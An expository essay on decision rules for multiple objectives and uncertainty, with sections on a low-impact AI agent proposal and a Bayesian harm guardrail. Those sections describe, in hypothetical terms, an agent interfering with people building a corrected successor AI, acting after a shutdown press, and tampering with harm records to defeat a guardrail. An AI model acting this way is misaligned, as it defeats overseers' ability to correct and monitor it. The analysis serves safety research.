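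When preferences are complete, the axiom is hard to dispute, because it then means that g is at least as good as f if every possible outcome of g is at least as good as every possible outcome of f. Lederman proves that when preferences are incomplete over enough trade-offs, the axiom conflicts with other standard axioms, in particular Independence. Independence requires that someone who prefers f to g still prefers f after both are mixed with the same chance of some third lottery. The usual theories of incomplete preferences give a person a set of utility functions and judge lotteries by expected value. These theories all satisfy Independence, so they all face this objection.

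Bewley's theory mostly avoids this problem, because his people can rank all the final outcomes and disagree only about probabilities. If no outcome of f were better than any outcome of g, f could not have a higher expected score than g under any belief. A similar problem can still arise before the final outcome is known, because a coin toss between two projects can pass even though each project fails. A fair toss between the high wall and the market has an average score of +2 if there is a flood and 0 if there isn't, so it passes under both forecasts. But a high wall in a flood is better than doing nothing, so the toss can lead to a good final outcome. In the contractors' case, no possible outcome counts as an improvement under the rule, because the objectives themselves conflict.

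The problem remains even if the rule allows some trade-offs between objectives. The council might accept a two-point loss on ecology for a ten-point gain on budget but remain undecided about a four-point gain, and the coin toss between the two contractors would still pass on average. Lederman attributes one solution to Manzini and Mariotti, which is to constrain preferences so that mixing two options incomparable with the status quo cannot produce one that beats it. He finds this implausible for someone who treats the objectives alike, since a person unsure about trading ecology for budget will probably be just as unsure about the reverse. He prefers to keep negative dominance and weaken Independence, and he shows that such a theory is consistent.

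The town is less likely to end up with a loss if it faces such choices often. If it tosses the coin for each of ten similar pairs of schemes and the scores are added together, it has about a 66% chance of ending with no loss on either objective. After a hundred tosses, the chance is above 99.9%. The series then has many possible outcomes that the council prefers to the status quo, so negative dominance doesn't forbid it. A council making many small, reversible decisions can therefore reasonably judge them by expected scores.

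A council making one large decision cannot rely on the average. Negative dominance also gives it little protection, because the lottery would satisfy the axiom with just a 1% chance of scoring +1 on both objectives. The council would do better to consider how bad the worst possible result is.

### An agent that compares every plan with shutting down

A 2015 AI safety proposal builds the status-quo rule into a software agent whose designers don't know which goal to give it. The proposal is part of research on low-impact AI, which *Low impact agency* says aims to give a powerful system an incentive not to change the world drastically while pursuing its goals.

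The designers write down a set V of candidate utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every outcome. Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change which outcomes rank higher, so the designers shift each one until the expected value of shutting down immediately is zero. The agent then chooses the policy π, a complete plan of action, that maximises

min over v in V of E[v(X) | O; π]

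where X is the outcome and O is a set of observations, supplied in advance, that tell the agent which world it is in. Shutting down scores zero on every function, so the policy that the agent chooses must have a lowest expected value of at least zero. No candidate function loses in expectation compared with shutting down.

The agent therefore applies the status-quo rule and maximin together. With the town's first three objectives as candidates, it would build the wetlands, but if farmland were added, it would shut down. If V contains both v and its opposite −v, the agent has nothing to gain by acting, for the same reason that the anglers and boat owners blocked every change to the water level. A single badly chosen objective is enough to make the agent useless, though not dangerous.

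The guarantee depends heavily on O. Suppose the agent can't tell which of two equally likely worlds it is in. One policy gives v₁ a gain of 10 and v₂ a loss of 6 in the first world, and the reverse in the second. The expected gain is 2 for each function, so the policy passes. But if the agent's designers know they are in the first world, they know that v₂ will lose 6. Giving the agent everything its designers know would fix this, but they cannot fully write it down. The agent also has to estimate what would happen after a shutdown, including how likely people are to build a better AI later, which is very difficult.

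**Learning the right function.** The designers may also want the agent to find out which candidate is correct. To allow this, the proposal evaluates each function on the assumption that it is the right one, because the evidence that the agent sees will depend on which one is right:

min over v in V of E[v(X) | O; π, v]

The agent doesn't need to say in advance how probable each function is. In the proposal's example, there are two candidates and three possible outcomes:

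| Outcome | Value under v₁ | Value under v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 5 |
| x₃ (compromise) | 3 | 3 |

Without evidence, the agent picks the compromise, which guarantees a value of 3. Suppose instead that it will first see a signal that points to the correct function 75% of the time. Choosing x₁ when the signal points to v₁ and x₂ when it points to v₂ has an expected value of 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75 whichever function is correct, so the agent follows the signal. It does so whenever the signal is right more than 60% of the time, because 5 × 0.6 = 3.

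Following the signal still leads to the wrong outcome a quarter of the time. If the compromise were the status quo, its value would be shifted to zero, and each of the other outcomes would be worth +2 to one function and −3 to the other. Following the signal would then have an expected value of +0.75 and pass the test, even though the wrong outcome would lose 3 points by the correct function.

Learning also conflicts with the guarantee. Suppose the designers already know that the signal points to v₁ and include this fact in O. The agent now compares x₁, worth 5 or 0, with the compromise, worth 3 either way, and picks the compromise. It cannot use a signal in O to favour one function over another, because it has no prior probabilities to update. The designers need to put as much as possible into O for safety, but the agent cannot learn its goal from anything in O, and the proposal does not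 solve this problem.

**A preferred goal.** Another extension gives the agent a goal u that the designers think is probably right. The agent maximises

ε × E[u(X) | O; π, u] + min over v in V of E[v(X) | O; π, v]

where ε is a small positive number. If u also scores zero at shutdown, the loss on any candidate function cannot exceed ε times the expected gain on u, because otherwise shutting down would score higher. A smaller ε therefore gives tighter protection.

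The extra term lets the agent accept small losses, but the agent won't necessarily choose a mild compromise. With farmland included, maximin rejects all the flood schemes and does nothing. If net budget is the preferred goal, adding the extra term gives the dam a score of 10ε − 6, the levees 5ε − 3 and the wetlands ε − 1. Doing nothing wins until ε reaches 0.6, where the dam and the levees tie with it. Above 0.6 the dam wins, and the wetlands never do. If flood safety is the preferred goal, the wetlands win when ε is between 0.5 and about 0.83, and the dam wins above that. So the designers need to know quite a lot about the available plans before choosing either u or ε.

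This extension was meant to make the agent respond to a shutdown button. If people are less likely to press the button when u is the correct goal, the agent loses little on the first term by becoming more cautious after a press. But a more cautious agent may still act: if it has already reduced some candidate functions while pursuing u, it may respond to the press by trying to raise the lowest of them. In the town, it might stop work on the dam and start re-engineering the river to bring back the fish, when the operators wanted it to do nothing.

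Readers of the proposal also objected that V may contain a mistaken function. If the agent predicts that people will later notice the mistake and build a new AI without it, the agent can score higher on the mistaken function by stopping them or tampering with the new AI. The reply was that the status quo already includes people building that AI, so interfering would score worse than a shutdown on the functions the new AI serves, and the rule would forbid it. This works only if the new AI's goals are among the candidates in V. If the designers included a wrong function and also left out the correct one, nothing in V protects the correct one.

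One function may also absorb all the agent's effort. Setting every function to zero at shutdown prevents any of them from starting far below the rest, but one may still be much harder to raise. Suppose the agent has 11 units of resources, and one unit raises v₁ by 1 point but v₂ by only 0.1. Maximin spends 1 unit on v₁ and 10 on v₂, raising each by 1 point. Spending all 11 units on v₁ would raise it by 11 points without lowering v₂. Suggestions in the discussion included a softer minimum and a rule that begins close to an ordinary sum and approaches maximin as the agent's resources grow. The second makes sense because an agent with few resources can do little harm, but someone still has to decide how quickly the rule should approach maximin.

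### Unanimity among people

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers proposals for an AI that would act on the wishes of billions of people. In one, each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate as if chance will settle the vote. Someone who wants everybody else to suffer then has great bargaining power, because the others will make concessions to avoid that result. Allowing delegates to vote only for Pareto improvements would remove this power. But the post argues that this would leave no options, because anything a powerful AI does, including doing nothing, makes somebody in a large group worse off.

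Whether inaction harms anyone depends on the baseline. When the baseline is what would happen if the AI did nothing, inaction makes no one worse off, so the status-quo rule permits it. The rule may well permit nothing else, because among billions of people some will object to almost any change, and a few will object simply because it benefits someone they dislike. If each person's own preferences decide what counts as being worse off, those objections count as much as any other.

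Political theorists have long debated unanimity for ordinary legislatures. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask what share of the votes a person would want laws to require if they didn't yet know which laws would be proposed. External costs are the losses people suffer when others pass laws against their interests. These fall as the required share rises and reach zero under unanimity. Decision costs are the time and effort spent reaching agreement. These rise steeply near unanimity, because anyone whose consent is essential can hold out for a better deal. A sensible person picks the share that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

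Suppose a town has ten wards, and a rule that requires k of them to agree has external costs of 2 × (10 − k) and decision costs of k² ÷ 8. Requiring eight wards gives the lowest total, 4 + 8 = 12, compared with 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 for six wards and 0 + 12.5 = 12.5 for all ten. If the external costs of being overruled rise from 2 to 3 points per missing ward, unanimity has the lowest total. This fits the case for requiring unanimity before risking harm to a river that might never recover, but not for choosing the colour of the town's benches.

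Douglas Rae, a political scientist, replied that unanimity favours the status quo. If one ward blocks a flood wall that nine others want, the nine suffer, and a calculation that counts only harm from laws that pass omits that harm. Rae proposed in 1969 that a person who doesn't know which side they will be on should want the rule that most often gives them the result they voted for. With three voters who each support a proposal half the time, independently of each other, majority rule does this 75% of the time. Unanimity does it 62.5% of the time, because a person who votes against always gets the result they voted for, but a person who votes in favour gets it only a quarter of the time.

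Rae's calculation assumes that an unwanted change and a blocked improvement are equally bad. Someone who would much rather miss a benefit than suffer a loss can reject that premise and keep the veto. For flood defences, though, the premise looks reasonable, since a family whose house floods because the council did nothing is no better off than one whose house floods because of a badly built dam.

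The best-known historical case is the liberum veto in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. Any one deputy could end a session and cancel every law it had already agreed. Historians usually date the first use to 1652, when Władysław Siciński refused to let a session run past its time limit. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws. The constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the veto, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

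Historians commonly give the veto part of the blame, because it kept the Sejm from raising the taxes and the army the country needed. Many treat it as much a symptom as a cause. The Sejm had sought unanimous agreement long before 1652 and had usually reached it by bargaining. Later deputies often used the veto on behalf of rival magnates or of foreign courts that paid them, and Russia and Prussia worked to preserve it. The country had also suffered devastating wars. Majority voting did not save the country either. The Sejm that ratified the first partition in 1773 had formed a confederation, a procedure that suspended the veto.

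The veto was also harsher than the status-quo rule, since an objection to one law cancelled all the other laws too, and a deputy didn't have to show that a law harmed anyone. Under the status-quo rule, a scheme fails only if someone measures or forecasts a loss, and the council can check that claim. However, a developer may try to bribe the surveyor instead of a deputy.

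## Applying the rules when outcomes are uncertain

Even an honest surveyor can seldom promise that the wetlands will raise the river's ecology score by exactly 3 points. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the new reed beds take hold and ecology scores +3, and a 5% chance that an invasive weed chokes them and it scores −5. The council has a floor of −2 on ecology. Whether the wetlands pass depends on what has to stay above the floor:

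| What the council tests | Wetlands' result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (−5) = 2.6 | Yes |
| Worst possible score | −5 | No |
| Chance of falling below −2, with a limit of 10% | 5% | Yes |
| Chance of falling below −2, with a limit of 1% | 5% | No |

In symbols, the expected-score test requires E[x_i(a)] ≥ f_i. The worst-case test requires x_i(a, s) ≥ f_i in every state of the world s. The chance limit requires P(x_i(a) < f_i) ≤ q_i, where q_i is the largest chance of a breach on objective i that the council will accept.

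The expected-score test lets a possible good outcome offset a possible bad one. If success scored +100 instead of +3, the wetlands would pass even with a 5% chance of scoring −1,900. A council that set the floor to stop budget gains from offsetting a dead river probably doesn't want possible gains for the river to offset it either.

The worst-case test has the opposite fault. It may leave the council nothing to build, because someone can think of a bad enough accident for almost any scheme, while doing nothing still scores zero.

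A chance limit is less extreme, but it doesn't account for how far below the floor the score might fall. The wetlands would still pass the 10% limit if failure scored −500. The council can include that in the test by averaging the worst tenth of the possible outcomes. Half of that tenth scores −5 and half scores +3, so the average is −1 and the wetlands pass. If failure scored −500, the average would be −248.5. Banks use this measure and call it expected shortfall.

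Small chances also add up across objectives. A council with ten objectives that wants to keep the overall chance of a breach to 10% at most can allow a 1% chance on each, whether or not the breaches are independent. Chances add up over time too. If each of twenty decisions has an independent 5% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 64%.

### Averaging before or after taking the minimum

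Maximin needs a single score on each objective, so a council facing uncertain scores has to decide when to average them. Take the coin toss between the two contractors, which gives (+4, −2) or (−2, +4) on budget and ecology with equal chance. The expected score is +1 on both objectives. If the council averages first and then takes the minimum, it values the toss at +1. But whichever way the coin lands, one objective ends up at −2. If the council takes the minimum first and then averages, it values the toss at −2:

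min_i E[x_i] = +1, but E[min_i x_i] = −2

Averaging each objective's scores across outcomes and then taking the lowest average never gives a lower value than taking the lowest score in each outcome and then averaging. In every outcome, the lowest score is at most the score on any particular objective, so the average of the lowest scores is at most any objective's average. The two values are equal if the same objective does worst in every outcome; otherwise, averaging first gives the higher value.

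A second toss gives (+4, +4) or (−2, −2). Its expected scores are also +1 and +1, so a council that averages first rates the two tosses equally, even though only the second has a chance, an even one, of improving both objectives. Taking the minimum first and then averaging gives +1 for the second toss and −2 for the first.

The order matters only when the council treats objectives and outcomes differently. The result is the same in either order if the council takes the worst score over both, or if it adds scores across objectives and averages them across outcomes.

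Soft maximin has the same problem. Using the first three objectives and the SFELLA curve, the levees score a total of 1.68. If the council first averages the wetlands' ecology score to 2.6, the wetlands total 3.07 and rank first. If it applies the curve to each outcome before averaging, the 5% chance of −5 subtracts about 7.4. The wetlands then total −4.3, which ranks below doing nothing, and the council builds the levees.

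The council should take the minimum first for a single large decision, where it cannot rely on the average, and keep averaging first for many small ones. Averaging first also has some appeal when the objectives stand for people. If the council can protect only one of two districts, a coin toss gives both a fair chance, and residents may prefer that to a decision for one side. This reason does not apply to an objective such as a river's health, because a river gains nothing from a fair chance. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* notes that Rawls's principle can also be read very differently depending on whether one evaluates social value ex post, meaning after the uncertainty is resolved.

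### Four rules for unknown probabilities

The council may not know that the chance of failure is 5%. If another ecologist estimates it at 15%, the wetlands meet the 10% limit only under the first estimate. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. To illustrate them without multiple objectives, we can use the flood projects that each have one overall score u(a, s) in each state s. The hydrologists' estimates of the chance of a major flood range from 20% to 60%.

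- Wald's maximin picks the option with the highest score in its worst state, min_s u(a, s).
- Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility starts from a set Π of probability distributions. It picks the option with the highest value of min over π in Π of E_π[u(a)], the expected score under the least favourable distribution.
- Savage's minimax regret picks the option with the smallest value of max_s [max_b u(b, s) − u(a, s)]. The difference in brackets is the regret, or how far the option falls short of the best one available in that state.
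- Maximin safety picks the option with the largest value of min_s [u(a, s) − min_b u(b, s)]. The difference here is the margin over the worst option available in that state.

| Project | Major flood | No major flood | Lowest score | Lowest expected score | Largest regret | Smallest safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High wall | +10 | −4 | −4 | −1.2 | 8 | 0 |
| Low wall | +6 | −1 | −1 | +0.4 | 5 | 3 |
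| Market | −6 | +4 | −6 | −2.0 | 16 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Maximin and maximin safety pick doing nothing. Maxmin expected utility and minimax regret pick the low wall.

**Wald's maximin.** Ismail (2020), in *One for all, all for one*, says that maximin reasoning makes perfect sense in zero-sum games, where one player's loss is the other's gain. In other games, it can mean preparing for a move that would hurt the opponent as well as you. The weather is not an opponent, so the council has no reason to expect the conditions that would be worst for whatever it builds.

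The choice under maximin also depends on the baseline. Suppose the council scores doing nothing at −10 in a major flood and 0 in a dry period, then adds each project's effect. The lowest scores are now −4 for each wall, −16 for the market and −10 for doing nothing, so under maximin the council would build one of the walls. If the council scores only changes from the status quo, doing nothing scores 0 in every state, even a major flood. Regret and safety margins compare options within each state, so they are the same on both scales.

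Ismail reports that Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) derived **maxmin expected utility** from axioms for a cautious chooser who holds a set of beliefs. If Π contains a single distribution, the rule maximises expected score. If Π contains every distribution, including certainty of each state, it becomes Wald's maximin. A council can therefore adjust its caution by widening or narrowing Π. If the highest estimate of the chance of a major flood stays at 60%, the best choice under the rule is to do nothing when the lowest estimate is below one in seven, to build the low wall when it is between one in seven and three in seven, and to build the high wall when it is above three in seven. The rule gives every option a number and so ranks them all, whereas Bewley's unanimity rule uses the same kind of set but leaves many pairs of options unranked.

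Minimax regret and maximin disagree when the choice is between a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 10 in one state and 0 in the other. Maximin takes the sure 1 because the gamble could pay 0. Minimax regret takes the gamble because it falls at most 1 short of the better option, while the sure 1 could fall 9 short.

That looks like the more sensible choice. Minimax regret avoids maximin's pessimism, but neither rule uses whatever the council knows about how likely the good state is. Even if the good state has one chance in a million, minimax regret still gives up the sure 1. With two options and two states, it always gives the same answer as treating the states as equally likely.

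**Maximin safety.** Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, propose this rule partly to explain the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option changes the choice among the others. In an experiment they describe, 106 people could take $6 or a good pen, and 36% took the pen. Another 115 people could also choose an ugly pen. Only 2% took it, but 46% took the good pen.

The rule reproduces this pattern. In one of Gulko and Leung's examples, a travel camera is worth 4 both on safari and at a football tournament, while a sports camera is worth 2 on safari and 6 at the tournament. Each is the worse camera in one state, so both have a safety margin of 0. Adding an obsolete camera worth 3 in both states raises the travel camera's margin to 1 and leaves the sports camera's at 0, so the rule picks the travel camera. Adding the obsolete camera doesn't change the choice under minimax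 regret, because a dominated option is never better than every other option in any state.

Gulko and Leung also argue that the rule can be a good guide to choice. Hunters running from a bear need only outrun the slowest of their group, so their margin over the worst runner matters. But being better prepared than its neighbour does not protect a town from a flood. In the table, doing nothing has a large margin partly because the market does so badly in a flood. If the council drops the market, the margin for doing nothing falls to 0 and the low wall wins. A developer could make doing nothing win again by putting a reckless proposal back on the list.

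The rules can also lead to different choices. Gulko and Leung give four options with scores of (1, 9), (3, 6), (2, 7) and (4, 4) in two states. Maximin picks the fourth, minimax regret the third and maximin safety the second. Maximax, which selects the option with the best possible outcome, picks the first. Maxmin expected utility picks the first, second or fourth, depending on the highest probability of the first state in its set of probability distributions.

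### Bounds instead of probabilities

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) considers governments and doctors whose evidence fits several theories. He writes that maximizing expected welfare suits planners who find it credible to put a subjective probability on each possibility, while maximin and minimax regret are for planners who don't. Under maximin, as he describes it, a planner considers only the worst outcome an action may yield. Under minimax regret, the planner compares an action's outcome with the best achievable in the same state, which measures how much the planner loses by not knowing the state. He doesn't claim that any of the three rules finds the best action. When neither of two actions dominates the other, a planner can defend a choice as reasonable but not as optimal.

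His main illustration compares two medical treatments. Suppose the evidence shows only that the survival rate is between 40% and 50% under treatment A, and between 30% and 90% under B. Maximin picks A because its lower bound is higher. The largest possible regret is 90 − 40 = 50 points if everyone gets A and 50 − 30 = 20 points if everyone gets B, so minimax regret picks B. With two treatments, minimax regret picks the one whose range has the higher midpoint.

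The two rules differ again if the planner can divide the patients. Maximin still gives everyone A. Minimax regret gives B to a share of them equal to

(U_B − L_A) ÷ [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

where L and U are the lower and upper bounds. Here the share is 50 ÷ 70, or about 71%. If B turns out to be 50 points better, the 29% on A lose an average of 14.3 points across all patients. If A turns out to be 20 points better, the 71% on B lose the same average. Dividing the patients therefore cuts the largest possible regret from 20 points to 14.3. A council can't build 71% of a dam, but it could try wetlands on one stretch of the river and levees on another.

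Manski also criticises a common way of protecting the status quo, which is to recommend a new treatment only if a trial rejects the hypothesis that it does no better than the old one. By convention, researchers allow a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis and a 10–20% chance of missing a real improvement. There is no stated reason for treating the two errors so differently, and the size of the loss plays no part. Regret is the chance of each error multiplied by the loss it causes. A 5% chance of adopting a treatment that is 1 point worse means an average loss of 0.05 points, while a 20% chance of missing one that is 10 points better means an average loss of 2 points. The same criticism applies to a council that demands near-certainty before it leaves the status quo.

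The bounds depend on assumptions. In another of Manski's examples, data on three clinicians' patients put the probability of survival at 0.4 to 0.7 for the first group, 0.2 to 0.6 for the second and 0.5 to 1 for the third. If all three groups have the same true probability, it must lie in all three ranges, which leaves 0.5 to 0.6. This narrower range is more useful but less believable, because one clinician may have sicker patients. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. A council may therefore favor strong assumptions if it already wants to build, or cite the wide bounds if it wants to wait.

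### Harsanyi's flight and Rawls's conditions

Harsanyi's example of the two patients was about the worst-off person, but he also attacked maximin as a rule for uncertain outcomes. He imagined someone in New York who can take either a tedious, badly paid job there or an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst result of staying is a poor job, while the worst result of going is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore rules out the Chicago job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the job.

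Harsanyi argues that maximin breaks a continuity requirement. Suppose the poor job scores 0, the good job 100 and death −1,000,000. Flying has the higher expected score if the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 10,000, and real flights are much safer than that. As the chance shrinks towards zero, the expected score of flying rises smoothly towards 100, but its value under maximin stays at −1,000,000 until the chance is exactly zero, then jumps to 100.

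Harsanyi adds that a person who followed maximin could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. But staying at home isn't perfectly safe either, and his job example works only because he treats the chance of dying in New York from other causes as zero. If every possible accident counts, both jobs have the same worst outcome and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. To get an answer from the rule, someone has to decide which possibilities to leave out, which requires judging how likely they are.

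The flight does not refute Rawls's own view of the rule. He rejected maximin where probabilities are known, as *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* points out, and he did not accept it for every case of uncertainty. He defended it for choices with three features:

1. The chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities.
2. The chooser cares little about gaining more than the minimum that the maximin option guarantees.
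3. The other options have possible outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls thought that the choice of principles for a society had all three. His imagined choosers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes them, know general facts about psychology and economics but nothing about their own characteristics. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, explains that Rawls thought this ignorance leaves no basis for probability calculations, whereas Harsanyi gave each chooser an equal chance of being any of the society's n members. Harsanyi did so partly because it gives everyone's interests the same weight, and he concluded that the choosers would maximise average welfare.

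Chung also reports positions in between. Lara Buchak accepts the equal chances but has the choosers weight bad outcomes more heavily, so they give the worse-off extra weight but not absolute priority. H. Orri Stefánsson has them prefer known chances to unknown ones, which leads to another form of egalitarianism. He suggests that an argument so sensitive to its assumptions may not settle the dispute. Chung tries to avoid having to choose a decision rule. In his economic model, when people's productive abilities differ enough, utilitarianism leaves everyone better off than Rawls's principles do, so anyone who respects dominance should choose it.

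Rawls later relied mainly on the second and third conditions, and they are the strongest part of his defence. Suppose one flood plan guarantees 50 points, and another scores 60 if a new type of barrier works but −10,000 if it fails. The second has the higher expected score only if the chance of failure is below 0.1%. A council that cannot show the chance is that low should take the guarantee, and it doesn't need a more exact estimate to decide.

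Harsanyi would have agreed. He granted that maximin sometimes gives reasonable answers, but only where its choice has an expected utility as high as the best available, or almost as high. That seems right, and it leaves maximin as a shortcut whose use the council can check. The council works out how likely the bad outcome would have to be for the cautious option to win, then asks whether it can rule out a chance that high. For the Chicago job it can, and for an untested barrier it probably can't. The shortcut also fails when the third condition holds for every option. If families will drown unless the council builds something, doing nothing has an unacceptable outcome too, and it should not win merely because the council has set its score to zero. (Some versions of the precautionary principle run into the same difficulty.)

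In reply to the example of the patients, Rawls wrote in 1974 that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's institutions, not a doctor's decisions. Harsanyi answered that a health service faces the same choice as the doctor, but for hundreds of thousands of people, and asked what number of people could mark the boundary between micro and macro. Size alone is a poor reason to change rules, though large choices tend to be harder to reverse and to repeat.

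Harsanyi still saw a practical use for maximin as an approximation. If a study based on maximin puts the best top rate of income tax at 50%, a utilitarian can conclude that the rate should be no higher than that. Similarly, a council that uses maximin can treat the result as the cautious end of a range.

### Letting evidence limit the worst case

Maximin needs some way to leave out far-fetched possibilities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses evidence to do this. It proposes a guardrail that allows or blocks each action before an AI system takes it. The guardrail has a list of theories about how the world works, each of which gives a probability that the action will cause harm. It blocks the action if any theory that is still plausible given the data puts that probability above a fixed limit C.

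Harm is a yes-or-no event, and the town could say it occurs if any objective ends up below its floor. The guardrail would then limit the chance of harm, calculated under the most pessimistic plausible theory.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee whose members all explain the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its forecasts of harm, the other members' low forecasts can offset the correct member's high one. Using the highest forecast avoids this, because it cannot be lower than the correct one. In practice, some members are more credible than others, so the guardrail needs a rule for which forecasts to count.

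It does so with Bayes' rule. Each theory starts with a prior probability. After some data, its posterior probability is proportional to the prior times the probability that the theory gave to those data. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory belongs to the plausible set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are five theories about a new sluice gate:

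| Theory | Posterior | Running total | Posterior ÷ running total | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 90% |

With α at 0.1, the first three theories are plausible, and the highest harm probability among them is 8%. Lowering α to 0.02 adds the fourth theory and raises the highest probability to 30%. Lowering it to 0.005 adds the fifth and raises it to 90%. The average harm probability over all five, weighted by their posteriors, is about 3.5%. If the limit is 10%, a guardrail that uses this average permits the gate. The cautious guardrail also permits it with α at 0.1, but blocks it with α at 0.02 or 0.005.

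**The guarantee.** Let δ be the chance of failure that the designers will accept. If

α < δ × P(true theory)

where P(true theory) is the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the plausible set forever. The highest harm probability in the set is then never below the true one. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%. Then α must be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so a theory with one two-thousandth of the posterior can still block an action. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the designers have to choose α for the smallest prior that they think the true theory might have.

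**Why it holds.** Bengio and colleagues track W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability. W rises when misleading data make the true theory look less likely, but it does not rise on average. Suppose a coin is fair under the true theory and lands heads 90% of the time under a rival theory. Both theories have a prior of one half, so W starts at 2. After heads, the true theory's posterior is 0.5 ÷ 1.4 and W is 2.8. After tails, the posterior is 0.5 ÷ 0.6 and W is 1.2. Heads and tails are equally likely because the coin is fair, so the average W after one flip is (2.8 + 1.2) ÷ 2 = 2, the same as before.

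By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. With a prior of 1%, W starts at 100. For the posterior to fall to 0.05%, W would have to reach 2,000, twenty times its starting value, and the chance of that ever happening is at most 5%. If W never reaches 2,000, the true theory's posterior stays above α, and since the running total in the test is never more than 1, the theory stays in the set.

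The proof allows the data to depend on earlier actions, which matters for an agent that learns from what it does. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. After enough observations, the true theory has the highest posterior. From then on, the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability gives a harm probability at least as high as the true probability. This result doesn't require α, but it doesn't bound the number of observations needed.

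### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated bandit, a set of ten slot-machine arms with unknown average payouts. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. The agent knows each arm's features but not the hidden list, so it learns something about the other arms from every payout. Each arm's payouts vary randomly around its average, and the agent tends to choose the arms it expects to pay most.

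If a single payout exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the best arm's expected average payout, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail refuses all ten arms.

Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, the results ran as follows:

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
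| True harm probability, which a real guardrail could not know | Near zero with a low limit C; frequent with C at 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over all theories | None with a low limit; frequent with a higher one | Generally lower than with the true probability |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent, because it refuses few actions | Higher up to a point, then falling at C = 0.1 as early explosions cut episodes short |
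| Plausible set, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes more | Similar to the average, sometimes less |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it refuses almost every action |
| Largest product of posterior and harm probability | Few | Low |

The frequent explosions at a limit of 0.1 can occur even if the guardrail works correctly, because the limit applies to each step. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps is 93%. To keep the chance for the whole episode below 10%, the limit on each step would have to be about 0.4%.

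At middling values of α, the cautious guardrail did about as well as the average, which is simpler to compute, so the experiment gives little support for a middling α as the best compromise. Small values of α prevented explosions mostly by preventing action, and the theorem also applies at these small values. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible hidden lists, each with the same prior, so a 95% guarantee needs α below 0.05 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.00005.

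A second test measured how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. For larger values of α, this happened more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, where an overestimate is less useful. A designer who looked only at the overall rate would therefore think the guardrail safer than it is.

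### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem fails if the true theory is not on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unrefereed note that an automated filter on the forum LessWrong rejected, makes this its main objection. It argues that, for a system that acts in many areas of life, checking that the list contains a correct theory means checking that the system understands the world well enough to be safe, which is what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The note adds that the independent-data proof requires a countable list of theories, and that harm must be an event to which every theory can assign a probability.

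The note's standing is weak, but anyone can check its main point against the paper. Bengio and colleagues state the assumption openly there and show what can go wrong without it. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories on the list are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. The posterior then swings forever between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. If heads means harm, the guardrail will sometimes treat only the 30% theory as plausible and underestimate the true risk of 50%.

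Calling the argument circular goes too far, though, because every statistical guarantee rests on some assumption about where the data come from. Designers can make this assumption more believable by adding theories, but doing so also makes the guardrail more cautious. If all theories have equal priors, doubling their number halves each prior and so halves the largest α that the guarantee allows. The guardrail must then account for less probable theories, and the new theories may themselves predict harm. For example, a council that keeps adding flood scenarios to be sure of including the right one will find it harder to approve anything.

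Defining harm is also difficult because the agent might tamper with the record of it. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts harm with one that predicts only recorded harm. As long as the record is accurate, the data cannot separate the two, so a small enough α very probably keeps both in the plausible set. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can refuse the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the guardrail no longer gives this protection, because the false record may remove the correct theory from the set.

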